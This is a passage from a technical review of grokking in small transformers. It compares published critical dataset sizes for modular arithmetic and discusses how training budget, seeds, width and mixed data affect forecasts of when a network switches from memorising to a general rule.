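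### Why training from scratch gives a higher threshold

The two procedures give estimates that differ by a factor of about two. One network trained from scratch reached a test accuracy of about 0.7 with around 2,000 examples, whereas ungrokked networks reached the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept", because where training starts and how it proceeds affect which circuits a network learns.

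One of their checks suggests which estimate is closer to the long-run threshold. On small datasets, networks that started from the rule always ended with a lower training loss than networks that started from random parameters, so the randomly started networks had not reached the lowest training loss they could.

Limited training time is a large part of the problem. Power and colleagues found that training took 40–50% longer for each percentage point of data removed. At that rate, a tenfold longer run would lower the apparent threshold by only about six percentage points (ln 10 / ln 1.45 ≈ 6.2). The time also seems to rise faster than exponentially as the data shrink, so each further tenfold increase in run length would lower the threshold by less. The apparent threshold therefore falls slowly toward the long-run threshold as runs get longer.

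This slowdown, which Varma and colleagues list as an open puzzle, still has no full explanation. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) proposes that training is generally slow near points where the long-run solution changes from one kind to another. That fits the efficiency account, in which replacing the lookup table entirely with the rule lowers the penalty by an amount that shrinks to zero as the dataset approaches the critical size.

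Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, had the same difficulty with a two-layer network without attention. AdamW appeared to need less data than plain gradient descent, but Gromov could not rule out that gradient descent would also generalise from about 20% of the pairs if run for an extremely long time.

The effect of weight decay also suggests that estimates made by training from scratch partly reflect the speed of learning. Power and colleagues found that, with a budget of 100,000 steps, adding weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed, compared with most other changes to training. In the ungrokking experiments, the strength of weight decay made almost no difference. The comparison is imperfect because Power and colleagues compared training with and without weight decay, while the theory assumes that some is present. Still, a fixed budget would produce this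 pattern if weight decay speeds up the takeover without changing the dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient.

As a precaution, the forecaster can repeat the search with a longer budget. If the threshold falls, they should report it as an upper limit.

### One run is not enough

Near the threshold, the outcome also depends on the random seed. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a network with about 12,000 parameters on small modular tasks and recorded the share of seeds that generalised. On (a × b + c × d) modulo 10, none of ten seeds generalised when trained on about 8% of the possible inputs, four did with 20%, and all ten did with 30%. A single run at 20% could therefore have suggested either that this much data was enough or that it was not.

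Runs with the same seed did not always have the same outcome. When Ootani changed only the number of processor threads, which alters the order in which the computer adds numbers and so the rounding, 49 of 300 runs switched between success and failure, though the overall success rate did not detectably change. The threshold is therefore best defined as the dataset size at which, say, half of the seeds generalise. With ten seeds per size, Ootani treats differences in success rate of less than about 30 percentage points as noise.

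### Generalising below the threshold

Singh and colleagues' teacher experiments also show how much a threshold depends on the training signal. One-layer transformers trained from scratch with weight decay on addition and subtraction modulo 107 grokked when given 30% of the pairs, but not when given 25% or less. At 20%, they did not grok even after 30,000 iterations. When they had a teacher's output probabilities to learn from, they generalised with 20% of the pairs.

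The teacher may have changed the circuits' relative efficiency as well as the speed of learning. A lookup table that reproduces a probability for every possible answer stores more per example than one that stores only the correct answer, so it should need a larger norm. Singh and colleagues did not measure this. Either way, their result means that the minimum number of examples depends on more than the task and the network.

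They cite Varma and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues for a critical size of 25%, but the figures in both papers are much lower.

### A test borrowed from physics

A steep curve from one experiment is weak evidence that grokking is a phase transition like the freezing of water, though researchers often call it one. In physics, a true transition gets sharper as the system grows, while a smooth crossover stays gradual at any size. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied the standard test for this difference to modular addition.

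The test needs a measure of system size. They used the prime p, so a larger system is a task with more numbers, and they kept the network the same throughout. It also needs a measure of internal order. They fed unseen pairs through the trained network, recorded the activations of its last hidden layer, and compared how much these varied along different directions:

m = ln(variance along the five strongest directions / variance along all others)

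If the five strongest directions carry half of the variance, m is 0, and if they carry 90%, m is ln 9, or about 2.2. Learning the trigonometric rule should raise m, because the rule represents numbers with a few sines and cosines. Unlike test accuracy, m reflects a change inside the network, but it does not identify which circuit caused the change.

For each prime and training fraction, Bi and colleagues trained 50 networks from different seeds and computed a quantity called a cumulant, where the angle brackets are averages over seeds:

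U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

If all 50 networks have the same m, U is 2/3. If half have m = 4 and half have m = 1, U is about 0.41. U thus summarises how m is spread across the networks. At a true transition, the distribution of m should have the same shape at every system size, so the curves of U against training fraction, one for each prime, should all cross near one point.

They did. With 13 primes from 53 to 251, the crossings clustered around a training fraction of 0.390. A denser sweep with six primes from 149 to 397 put them at 0.418, and their spread narrowed from 0.057 to 0.019. Neither sweep showed a significant drift with the size of the prime. (Both estimates leave out crossings that lay away from the main cluster.)

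The evidence against a smooth crossover comes from the variation in m between seeds, which peaks near the boundary. In a crossover, this peak should level off as p grows. Bi and colleagues fitted two curves, each with two adjustable numbers: one keeps growing as a power of p, and the other levels off. The growing curve fitted better by 11.4 points on the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing models, in the first sweep and by 16.8 points in the second, denser sweep. If each prime contributes one data point, the levelling curve's squared error was about 2.4 times the growing curve's in the first sweep and about 16 times in the second. This is substantial evidence against this particular levelling curve, but six points are few, the primes span less than a factor of ten, and other forms of crossover remain possible.

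The test did not settle whether the change at the boundary is continuous or a jump. The cumulant fell below zero at the two largest primes, which suggests a jump. But a jump should also divide the networks into two distinct groups, and they did not divide that way.

It is also doubtful that the boundary at 0.39–0.42 is the point of equal efficiency. Bi and colleagues trained from scratch and stopped at 40,000 steps, so they counted a network that would have generalised later as one that did not. With batches of 512 examples, this limit also allowed far fewer passes through the data for large primes, about 320 for p = 397 compared with 13,000 for p = 53 at a training fraction of 0.4. On addition modulo 113, the boundary between grokking and memorisation moved with the strength of weight decay, but the point of equal efficiency should not depend on it.

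### Varying the network instead of the task

Bi and colleagues rejected parameter count as the size variable. They argue that changing a network's width or depth produces a different kind of system, whereas changing the prime enlarges a single family of tasks. Their results hold for a network of width 128, and they warn that its limited capacity could start to matter for much larger primes.

Some studies do vary model size. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) uses parameter count as its size variable, with six widths from 6,635 to 115,003 parameters. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) compares models of 0.82, 19 and 85 million parameters, but it looks for a critical weight decay, not a critical dataset size, and describes its data as underpowered.

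The objection of Bi and colleagues matters less to a forecaster than to a physicist, who wants the crossings to stay in one place as evidence of a transition. The forecaster wants to know whether and how the threshold moves as the width changes. A result at one width cannot show this, however precise it is, so the forecaster has to repeat the search at each width. With the protocol of Bi and colleagues, one width and one prime would take 500 runs (ten training fractions with 50 seeds each), or about 20 to 40 hours on an A100 graphics processor for networks of their size. Song and Ye varied model size but kept the training fraction at one half, so their runs do not locate a dataset threshold at any size.

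### The published thresholds side by side

The table gives thresholds for modular addition as shares of all possible pairs. The entry for *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) is only an upper limit because the study used a single training fraction, 20%, and grokking occurred there.

| Source | Modulus | Procedure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varma and colleagues | 113 | ungrokking, accuracy about 0.7 | 6–8% |
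| Varma and colleagues | 113 | from scratch, accuracy about 0.7 | about 16% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 113 | from scratch | 12–16% |
| *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* | 97 | from scratch | at most 20% |
| Singh and colleagues | 107 | from scratch | 25–30% |
| Singh and colleagues | 107 | with a teacher | at most 20% |
| Bi and colleagues | 53–397 | from scratch, spectral measure | 39–42% |

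At a modulus of 113, the thresholds range from about 800 to about 5,300 examples. Some of this spread comes from different procedures, as the two results from Varma and colleagues show. But Zhu and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both trained one-layer transformers from scratch, with the same learning rate and a weight decay of 1, and got thresholds that differ by a factor of about two. Their loss functions, batch sizes and moduli differed, and neither paper shows which of these differences matters.

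Comparing multiplication with addition gives an idea of the measurement error. Power and colleagues point out that, for numbers other than zero, multiplication modulo a prime p is the same task as addition modulo p − 1 with the symbols renamed, so the two should have almost the same threshold. In their first analysis, Bi and colleagues found thresholds of 0.411 for addition and 0.431 for multiplication, so a difference of two percentage points probably means little. The higher threshold for subtraction, 0.465, may reflect a real difference, since Power and colleagues also found that operations tend to need more data when the order of the numbers matters.

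Architecture can matter far more than this. In *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, Huang and Li (2025) studied two-layer networks whose units compute sines, which suits the trigonometric rule. They proved that the number of examples such a network needs grows roughly in proportion to the modulus p, while the number of pairs grows as p². Doubling p would then roughly halve the fraction of pairs needed. The proof assumes that training finds a network that fits the data best, which gradient descent may not do.

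The evidence on how the threshold changes with the modulus is mixed. Gromov found that the critical fraction falls as the modulus grows, whereas Bi and colleagues found no significant drift. Their step limit gave the larger primes fewer passes through the data, which might have hidden a decline. Ootani found that larger moduli need a larger fraction, but the inputs in those tasks were always the digits 0 to 9, so a larger modulus added possible answers without adding possible inputs.

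A forecaster therefore cannot compare a small network's threshold from one paper with a large network's threshold from another and attribute the difference to size. The thresholds have to be measured with the same procedure, training budget and definition of success at every size. Even then, a training budget that is ample for one width may be too short for another.

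## Turning a critical dataset size into a critical model size

The critical dataset size is the number of examples that a network of one size needs before the rule wins. Forecasting a takeover requires the reverse: the dataset is fixed, and the forecaster wants the size at which networks trained on it switch from one circuit to the other. Suppose that thresholds measured at several sizes trace a curve D_crit(w), where w is the network's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token). The crossover width w* for a dataset of D examples is then the solution of

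D_crit(w*) = D

For a fixed number of layers, a transformer's parameter count grows roughly with the square of its width, so a crossover width is easy to convert into a crossover size.

The direction of the curve matters most. If it falls, narrow networks keep the lookup table and wide ones learn the rule. If it rises, the reverse happens. If it is flat, there is no crossover size, because a given dataset is large enough for every network or for none.

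When the critical dataset size D_crit changes slowly with width w, a small error in D_crit causes a larger error in the predicted crossover width w*. For example, if D_crit is proportional to w^(−0.4), then w* is proportional to D^(−2.5), so a 10% error in D_crit changes w* by about 27% and the parameter count by about 60%.

The efficiency theory doesn't determine whether D_crit rises or falls as the model gets wider. Suppose, as in the invented example above, that the lookup table's norm grows as the cube root of the number of examples. D_crit is then proportional to the cube of the ratio between the rule's norm and the norm that the lookup table needs for some fixed number of examples. If doubling the width lowers that ratio by 10%, D_crit falls by 27%, and if it raises the ratio by 10%, D_crit rises by 33%. A 10% change in the ratio would be hard to detect in norms that vary as much between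 seeds as those that Varma and colleagues measured.

### Two curves and four regions

Huang and colleagues found that the critical dataset size fell as width increased, from about 4,000 examples at width 32 to about 3,000 at width 64. They trained one-layer transformers with widths from 32 to 64 on 2,000 to 4,000 examples of addition modulo 113, using 11 random seeds for each combination of width and dataset size.

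They combined this curve with a second one, the number of random answers that a network of each width can memorise, which rises with width. On a chart with width along the bottom and dataset size up the side, the two curves cross, and they mark out four regions:

- *Progression.* The dataset is larger than the network can memorise. The network stores some answers, and only the rule can reduce the error on the rest.
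- *Ungrokking.* The network can memorise everything, and the dataset is well below the critical size. Training ends with the lookup table.
- *Semi-grokking.* The network can memorise everything, and the dataset is close to the critical size. Accuracy on unseen pairs ends somewhere in the middle.
- *Grokking.* The network can memorise everything, and the dataset is above the critical size. The network memorises first and learns the rule later.

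The second name, "ungrokking", is slightly confusing because Varma and colleagues used the term for networks that learn the rule and then lose it, while networks in this region may never have learned the rule.

Progression and grokking can both end with high accuracy, but for different reasons. Huang and colleagues tracked the parameter norm in networks trained on 3,000 examples. At width 64 the norm fell as the network generalised, which fits a takeover driven by weight decay. At width 8 it rose, which fits a network that still needs larger weights to reduce its training error.

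### Testing the diagram

As width increases, networks trained on a fixed dataset smaller than the one at which the curves cross should pass through progression, ungrokking, semi-grokking and then grokking. Their accuracy on unseen pairs should rise, fall and rise again, a pattern called double descent because the error falls twice. If the dataset is larger than that, networks should go straight from progression to grokking, and their accuracy should only rise.

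Huang and colleagues tested this with 15 widths from 4 to 100 and four dataset sizes, again with 11 seeds each. The table presents their results in the same layout as the chart, and its boundaries are approximate.

| Training examples | Width below 24 | Width 24 to 40 | Width 44 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 and 5,000 | progression | progression, then grokking | grokking |
| 3,000 | progression | semi-grokking, accuracy dips at 28–36 | semi-grokking, then grokking |
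| 2,600 | progression | ungrokking, accuracy falls to zero | semi-grokking |

The prediction held. Double descent was pronounced at 2,600 examples, faint at 3,000 and absent at 4,000 and 5,000. Someone who had tested only the widths up to 40 in the bottom row would have wrongly concluded that larger networks generalise worse.

A second test changed the task to (a + b)² modulo 113. Huang and colleagues reasoned that this more complex rule should raise the critical dataset size, but that memorisation capacity should stay the same because swapping a and b still gives the same answer. They therefore expected double descent at dataset sizes where plain addition barely showed it. It did appear with 3,000 examples, and accuracy on unseen pairs fell to zero at width 24.

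This result supports the diagram, but the explanation may be incomplete. Squares modulo 113 take only 57 of the 113 possible values, so each answer holds about 5.8 bits of information, compared with 6.8 for addition. The lookup table may therefore be easier to store, which would also raise the critical dataset size. The experiment cannot separate this effect from that of a harder rule.

Song and Ye give a reason to doubt one of the diagram's boundaries. According to the diagram, a network with plenty of data should start memorising first once it is large enough to store the whole dataset, but some of their small transformers above that size still generalised without delay. They also found that, for several primes, the smallest networks to master the task had slightly too few parameters to store their training answers, which fits the idea of progression. The misplaced boundary matters less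 for forecasting the final state, because networks on either side of it eventually learn the rule with that much data.

### Extrapolating to width 128

Suppose a forecaster has only the two published thresholds, 4,000 examples at width 32 and 3,000 at width 64, and wants the threshold at width 128. A straight line loses 31.25 examples for each unit of width, which gives

3,000 − 31.25 × 64 = 1,000

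A power law multiplies the threshold by the same factor at each doubling of width. From 32 to 64 that factor was 3/4, so the next threshold is

3,000 × 3/4 = 2,250

Other curves fit the two points equally well. The threshold could fall by 1,000 at every doubling, or it could approach a floor. The table includes a curve with an arbitrarily chosen floor of 2,000, where the excess above the floor halves at each doubling. The last column gives the width at which 2,000 examples would be enough under each curve.

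| Curve through the two points | Threshold at width 100 | Threshold at width 128 | Crossover width for 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1,875 | 1,000 | 96 |
| Falls by 1,000 per doubling | 2,360 | 2,000 | 128 |
| Power law | 2,490 | 2,250 | 170 |
| Approaches a floor of 2,000 | 2,640 | 2,500 | none |

The thresholds from the two curves differ by a factor of 2.5 after a single doubling, and only one curve gives a crossover for 2,000 examples. The curves differ much less inside the measured range. For a dataset of 3,500 examples, the straight line gives a crossover width of 48 and the power law gives 44.

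Errors in the two points make the forecast even less certain. If each threshold could be off by 200 examples, the straight line's forecast for width 128 ranges from 0 to 2,000, and the power law's from about 1,870 to 2,690.

The straight line is the easiest to rule out, since it reaches zero examples at width 160, and no network can learn addition from no data. There is also a theoretical reason to expect a minimum number of examples. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) proves that, for a task like modular addition with M elements, on the order of M log M random examples are enough to keep the features of the generalising solution stable. This bound does not include the network's width. For M = 113, M log M is about 530 with natural logarithms, but the bound has an unknown constant factor, so this is not an estimate of the threshold.

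Huang and colleagues' double-descent runs provide a third constraint. With 2,600 examples, none of their networks reached the grokking region, even at width 100, so the threshold at that width was above 2,600. The first three curves in the table all put it lower, and the curve with a floor puts it only slightly higher. This suggests that the benefit of extra width was already shrinking between 64 and 100, though the power law would also meet the constraint if the threshold at width 32 were really 3,700.

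Other groups' results for networks of width 128 don't show which curve is right. The thresholds compared earlier range from about 800 examples, in the ungrokking runs of Varma and colleagues, to about 5,000, in the experiments of Bi and colleagues. This range is wider than the spread between the extrapolated curves, so a forecaster who has not fixed the procedure in advance could find a published result to support almost any of them. The threshold was above 2,600 at width 100 in Huang and colleagues' runs and no more than 2,000 at width 128 in Zhu and colleagues' one-layer network, but a difference in training is far more likely to explain this drop than the change in width.

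### A newer and weaker slope

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* measured how training time depends on both width and data, which allows an indirect check. It trained networks without attention, with widths of 128, 256 and 512, on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. Across the 297 runs that generalised, the number of steps needed followed approximately

steps ∝ width^(−0.27) × data^(−2.04)

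with further factors for the learning rate and weight decay. If the number of steps is fixed, a wider network can make do with less data. Solving for the data gives

data needed ∝ width^(−0.27/2.04) = width^(−0.13)

Doubling the width then reduces the data requirement by about 9%, compared with 25% between Huang and colleagues' two points. Such a flat curve is nearly impossible to invert reliably, because a dataset 10% smaller would need a network more than twice as wide.

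The estimate is rough because it rests on three widths, and most configurations had a single seed. The standard error of the width exponent is 0.10, so the reduction per doubling could plausibly be 6% to 12%. The formula also describes networks that did generalise, with 30% to 97% of all pairs, and a power law has no dataset size below which generalisation becomes impossible. The formula therefore gives the data needed to generalise within the training time allowed, which may behave differently from the dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient.

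Its fit also includes a term that links width to learning rate. The sign of this term implies that extra width helps less as the learning rate rises, although the paper gives the opposite interpretation. If the sign is right, even this weak trade-off between width and data holds only for some training settings.

The result also suggests that some of the 25% drop in Huang and colleagues' curve may come from a fixed training budget. Wider networks generalise in fewer steps, so under a fixed budget the threshold would fall with width even if the two circuits' relative efficiency did not change. Repeating the measurement with a much longer budget, or ungrokking at several widths, would show how much of the drop is due to the budget.

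### The opposite slope in language tasks

Zhu and colleagues found that larger networks need more data. They trained small transformers to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, varying the width from 16 to 256 in steps of 16 and the share of the 21,072 training reviews from 10% to 100%. As the width grew, accuracy stayed at or below 0.8 over a larger range of dataset sizes, and the average accuracy across all dataset sizes declined. When they varied the number of layers from 2 to 6, the deeper networks also needed more data.

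They describe the shifts as minor, since the models differ little in size, and do not expect well-trained large language models to behave the same way. The highest accuracies in their experiment also came from wide networks trained on most of the data, so width was mainly a disadvantage when data were scarce.

The film-review networks are probably not moving from progression into ungrokking, where Huang and colleagues also saw accuracy fall with width. That move would reconcile the two studies, but it requires the smallest networks to be unable to memorise their data. Each review's label holds one bit, so the full training set has about 21,000 bits to memorise. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, a network of width 16 has some 480,000 parameters in its token table alone. Even at Song and Ye's low storage rate, those parameters could store the labels many times over. The film-review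 networks should therefore lie to the right of the capacity curve, where extra width helps according to Huang and colleagues' diagram.

### What could reverse the direction

The starting weights are the most suspicious difference. Networks do not normally grok on film reviews, so Zhu and colleagues induced the delay by multiplying all the initial weights by 10 and using a weight decay of only 0.01. On modular addition they used a weight decay of 1 and did not need to enlarge the weights. They estimate the time to generalise as

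t ≈ ln(initial norm / norm at generalisation) / decay rate

With their learning rate of 0.001, weight decay shrinks the film-review weights by one part in 100,000 per step. If nothing opposes it, weight decay takes ln 10 × 100,000, or about 230,000, steps to undo a tenfold enlargement. In their main film-review run, the network generalised after about 350,000 steps, so much of the delay could be the time weight decay takes to undo the enlargement.

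This could penalise wider networks. A network of width 256 has about 16 times as many parameters in its token table as one of width 16, so if the individual weights start at the same scale, its initial norm is about four times as large. If both networks generalise at the same norm, the wider one needs ln 4 × 100,000, or about 140,000, more steps. A training run long enough for the narrow network could then be too short for the wide one, which would seem to need more data. The norm at which a network generalises may itself grow with width, which would shrink or remove the effect. Starting all the networks at the same total norm, or training them several times longer, would test this explanation.

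Addition also differs from sentiment classification in having an exact rule, and its circuits fall into two separate clusters. The sentiment of a review depends on many partial clues, and the film-review network peaked at about 87% accuracy on unseen reviews. A circuit that uses such clues makes mistakes on the training data, so the theory's flat norm curve for a rule may not apply to it. More width could make it easier to memorise the exceptions than to refine the clues, but neither study measured the norms needed to check this.

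The task alone can change how dataset size affects learning. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained the same transformer, with the same settings and starting rows, to predict how a row of 20 binary cells evolves under three different rules. Under one rule, more data sped up generalisation until the benefit levelled off. Under another, learning slowed again once the dataset passed an intermediate size. Under the third, which computes whether the number of ones among three neighbouring cells is odd or even, the network rarely generalised within the training budget.

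They found the same slowdown when networks had to produce the table of scores used to align two short DNA-like sequences. The dataset size that gave the fastest learning changed with the network's depth. They attribute the slowdown to the loss of accidental patterns, which help the network get started on small samples but fade as the sample grows. An experiment on the second rule supports this explanation. When the training rows had an excess of ones, which creates such patterns, networks learned in far fewer updates at the larger dataset sizes, even though the test rows were unbiased.

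On tasks like these, a network with a limited number of updates can fail because it has too few examples or too many. Whether larger datasets need more training can depend on whether training is measured in updates or in passes through the data. In the alignment experiments, So and colleagues found that larger datasets eventually required more updates but fewer passes. Zhu and colleagues used the whole dataset for every update on addition and batches of 128 on film reviews, so the network saw each example a very different number of times on the two tasks for the same number of updates.

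The definition of the threshold probably matters less for the direction. Huang and colleagues looked for near-perfect accuracy on unseen pairs, and the film-review comparison uses a contour at 0.8. A lower accuracy cutoff would reduce the threshold for both narrow and wide networks. It would reverse their order only if their accuracy curves crossed between the old and new cutoffs, which is possible on a task where accuracy rises gradually. Neither study measured the point of equal efficiency.

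The combination of enlarged weights, weak decay and limited training is therefore the most plausible cause of the reversal, followed by the nature of the task. Until someone tests this hypothesis, a forecaster cannot assume that a falling curve from modular addition applies to language. It is safest to measure the curve's direction on the task in question, with the large model's training recipe.

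### Adding data that the network can only memorise

A correct curve for one task may not apply to a model that learns many tasks at once. Huang and colleagues mixed 3,000 examples of modular addition with between 3,000 and 6,000 subtraction problems with random answers. The symbols + and − distinguished the two kinds of problem, so the sets never overlapped. They increased the network's size from one layer of width 64 to eight layers of width 1,024.

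Accuracy on unseen additions stayed negligible until the network was about 1,570 times larger than one trained on addition alone. If the smaller network had one layer of width 64, it had roughly 50,000 parameters and the larger one had nearly 80 million. The ratio is imprecise because the tested sizes were far apart and the researchers used the best of only three runs at each size.

Storage space cannot explain an increase this large. At Song and Ye's rate, 6,000 random answers take up about 52,000 parameters, so a network two or three times larger should have had room for everything. Doubling the random data from 3,000 to 6,000 examples also made little difference to the network size required, though it should have mattered if space were the problem.

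Huang and colleagues propose that the random answers prevent the usual switch from memorising to generalising because they follow no rule that the network could switch to, and that only a network with a lot of spare capacity uses some of it for the addition rule. When they split the network's feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, into one part for addition and another for the random answers, the ability to add appeared at a smaller model size. This suggests that the tasks interfere with each other, since both use the same number tokens, and the arrangement of numbers that suits the trigonometric rule may not suit an arbitrary table.

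This is a much larger source of forecasting error than the choice between a straight line and a power law. A language model has to memorise names, dates and quotations alongside anything it learns as a rule, so a crossover size measured on one task alone could be far too small. However, the factor of 1,570 cannot be used as a correction in other settings. Random answers are an extreme case, since most facts in text have some regularity, and other data could help if they required part of the same rule.

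A better approach is to measure the threshold inside a mixture. In the experiment, the required size had already jumped with 3,000 random answers and hardly changed after that, so most of the effect must come from the first 3,000. Training small networks of several widths with 100, 300 and 1,000 random answers added would show whether the crossover size rises gradually or jumps as soon as the network has anything it can only memorise.

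## Forecasting from how fast each circuit is learned

A fixed training budget probably distorts several of the dataset thresholds described so far. Another approach is to measure how long networks of each size take to learn each circuit, then look for the size at which the two times are equal.

### Model size in place of training time

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, treated a network as a set of patterns that it learns at different speeds. In their model, a pattern classifies a training example correctly at time t with probability

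p(t) = m / (1 + e^(−s(t − h)))

where m is the largest share of examples the pattern can ever get right, s is its learning speed and h is the time at which it reaches half of m. Each pattern also has a fixed accuracy on unseen examples. Three patterns are enough to produce grokking: a fast heuristic, a lookup table that comes slightly later and generalises badly, and a slow rule that the network prefers once it has it. Modular division really does have a fast heuristic. Early in training the network learns that 0 divided by anything is 0, which covers about 1% of the pairs modulo 97 and causes a small early bump in test accuracy.

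Davies and colleagues also proposed that increasing model size can have a similar effect to training for longer. To test this, they trained transformers of many widths on division modulo 97 for 400,000 steps. At a fixed number of steps, test loss first fell as width increased, then rose sharply around the width at which networks could fit the training data, and then fell again. They call this model-wise grokking.

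A simple explanation is that larger networks learn in fewer steps. If every network memorises first and finds the rule later, and larger networks do both sooner, then at a fixed step count small networks will have learned little, medium-sized ones will have memorised, and large ones will have found the rule. A forecaster who knew how the time to learn the rule falls with size could then calculate the size needed for a given number of training steps. But the model above has no variable for size, and the modeller chooses its learning speeds, whereas a forecast needs measured speeds.

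### Capacity in bits

Song and Ye measured them, in a study that they first presented as *Model Capacity Determines Grokking through Competing Memorisation and Generalisation Speeds*. They began with memorisation capacity, adapting the method of Morris and colleagues, which treats memorisation as compression. Their networks choose among 115 tokens, the numbers 0 to 112 plus two symbols, so writing down a random label takes log₂ 115 ≈ 6.85 bits. If a trained network gives the right label probability q, the label takes only log₂(1/q) bits, and the saving is

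6.85 + log₂ q

Compared with random guessing, a network that gives every correct label a probability of 0.99 saves 6.83 bits per example. On random labels, the total saving grows with the dataset until the network can't memorize any more.

Song and Ye applied this to six small widths and eight dataset sizes. The maximum amount a network stored rose almost linearly with its parameter count, with the slope of 0.785 bits per parameter given earlier (95% interval 0.77 to 0.83). The largest network had about 21,000 parameters, so applying this figure to networks ten times larger is an extrapolation. Morris and colleagues' estimates for individual models ranged from 3.0 to 4.2 bits per parameter in 32-bit precision, so capacity is only roughly proportional to size.

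Capacity estimates also depend on how long training lasts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured the capacity of adapters, small sets of extra parameters trained on top of an existing language model. For several models, the measured capacity was zero on the largest random dataset. The adapters had learned the overall statistics of random tokens, but within 16,000 steps they had not compressed any single sequence enough to count toward the measure. The study therefore treats its capacity figures as lower bounds.

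The first version of Song and Ye's paper reported a capacity of 2.16 bits per parameter, almost three times the current figure. The main reason for the drop is probably that the newer runs use dropout, a training method that randomly switches off some internal signals. The original capacity runs did not use it, although the rest of the experiments did.

### Two learning times

The main experiments used two-layer transformers with one attention head, trained on half of all pairs for modular division, for up to 5,000 epochs. Song and Ye varied the width and recorded two times:

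- *Memorisation time* is the number of epochs a network needs to reach 99% training accuracy on random labels, with as many examples as the real training set has.
- *Generalisation time* is the number of epochs it needs to reach 99% accuracy on unseen pairs of the real task.

The time to memorise the data and the time to learn the rule are each averaged over the seeds that succeeded. Both times fall as networks grow, but memorisation time falls faster at first, so the two curves cross. Networks smaller than the crossing size should learn the rule before they could have memorised the data, while larger ones should memorise first.

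They compared the crossing with the onset of grokking, which they define as the smallest network in which all ten seeds fit the training data before generalising. This definition is lenient because a lag of one epoch counts. At a prime of 113, networks 62 to 66 units wide all met it, but the shortest lag among the ten seeds was two or three epochs, compared with thousands for the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed.

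### Why room for the lookup table is not enough

Division modulo 113 has 12,656 valid pairs, so the training set has 6,328 examples and its labels hold 43,318 bits. At 0.785 bits per parameter, a network needs about 55,200 parameters to store them.

Morris and colleagues enlarged the dataset for a model of fixed size, and wrote that models memorise until their capacity is full and then begin grokking. By "grokking" they meant that the model starts to generalise, whether or not there is a delay. Song and Ye instead used the same capacity measure to predict that a delay should appear as soon as a network has room for the whole training set. But, as noted earlier, some networks well above that size generalised immediately.

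The reason is that memorisation is extremely slow when the lookup table barely fits. Across all ten primes in the main experiment, memorisation time approximately followed

memorisation time ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1 f) epochs

where f is the fraction of the network's capacity that the dataset would fill. At f = 0.1 this gives 37 epochs, at 0.25 about 190, and at 0.5 about 3,100. At f = 1, where the table exactly fits, it gives some 800,000.

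Longer runs suggest that the formula underestimates training time near full capacity. Two networks with 114,000 parameters, about twice the minimum, needed 10,416 and 11,724 epochs to memorise the random labels, roughly four times the predicted number. Four slightly smaller networks, with 92,000 or 99,000 parameters, had not finished after 30,000 epochs. On real division, by contrast, every network of width 48 or 56 (85,000 or 114,000 parameters) learned the rule within 5,000 epochs at each of five strengths of weight decay.

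Song and Ye suggest an explanation based on interference. Suppose that protecting each stored example blocks c of the P directions in which training could move the parameters. If the blocked directions are random, one stored example leaves a fraction 1 − c/P of an attempted update (measured by its squared length), and n examples leave

(1 − c/P)^n ≈ e^(−nc/P)

Setting c to 114, one for each wrong answer, makes the exponent 13.1 × f at this prime, close to the measured 11.1. On these assumptions, about 5% of an update survives in a network of 241,000 parameters, compared with 0.0002% in one of 55,200. The match is only suggestive, because c was chosen after the data were known and real training does not block directions at random. The exponent also depends on training settings. In a separate analysis, replacing batches of 512 examples with the full dataset reduced the exponent from 17.6 to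 7.2, so a forecaster needs to keep the batch size fixed when comparing models.

### How well the crossing predicts the onset

The main test used the ten primes from 97 to 139. The rank correlation between crossing and onset was 0.988, meaning that one neighbouring pair was in the wrong order. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a larger prime means more data to memorise, so many quantities that grow with the prime would rank the onsets almost as well. The crossing was typically 48% above the onset.

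The comparison with simpler predictors is better evidence. Adding the crossing to a regression on either the prime or the capacity match (the size at which the lookup table just fits) greatly improved the fit. Adding the prime to a regression on the crossing gave no detectable improvement. The results show that the crossing adds information within this sample, but with ten data points and no held-out primes, they don't show how large its errors would be on other primes.

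The test is also not a forecast in the ordinary sense, because the predictor and the outcome are partly the same measurement. The generalisation time and the delay come from the same accuracy curves, read at 99% and 98%. Song and Ye call the crossing a diagnostic for this reason. Locating the crossing also requires training networks on both sides of it, and those runs already show which networks grok.

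The results are weaker when other settings change. The table shows for how many combinations of prime and setting Song and Ye could locate both the crossing and the onset, and how far the crossing typically lay above the onset at each setting.

| What they varied | Cases located | Crossing divided by onset |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, 0 to 3 | 19 of 42 | 1.4 to 4.6 |
| Learning rate | 6 of 25 | 1.3 to 4.3 |
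| Training fraction, 30% to 70% | 14 of 25 | 1.1 to 2.2 |
| Scale of the starting weights | 5 of 15 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| Depth, 2 to 10 layers | 2 of 25 | 1.4 and 1.8 |
| Addition in place of division | 5 of 5 | 2.4 |
| Multiplication in place of division | 5 of 5 | 2.5 |

The ratio has to be recalibrated for each setting. Within some settings the crossing orders the primes well. At a weight decay of 0.3, for example, it ranks all six correctly. But for weight decay, learning rate and the two other operations, the crossing adds nothing detectable to a regression on the prime and the setting. The results for depth and starting weights are inconclusive, because depth has only two cases, too few to show a trend, and the correlation across the five cases for starting weights could easily be chance. The lack of clear evidence on depth is a serious gap for anyone forecasting for large models, which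 are much deeper than two layers.

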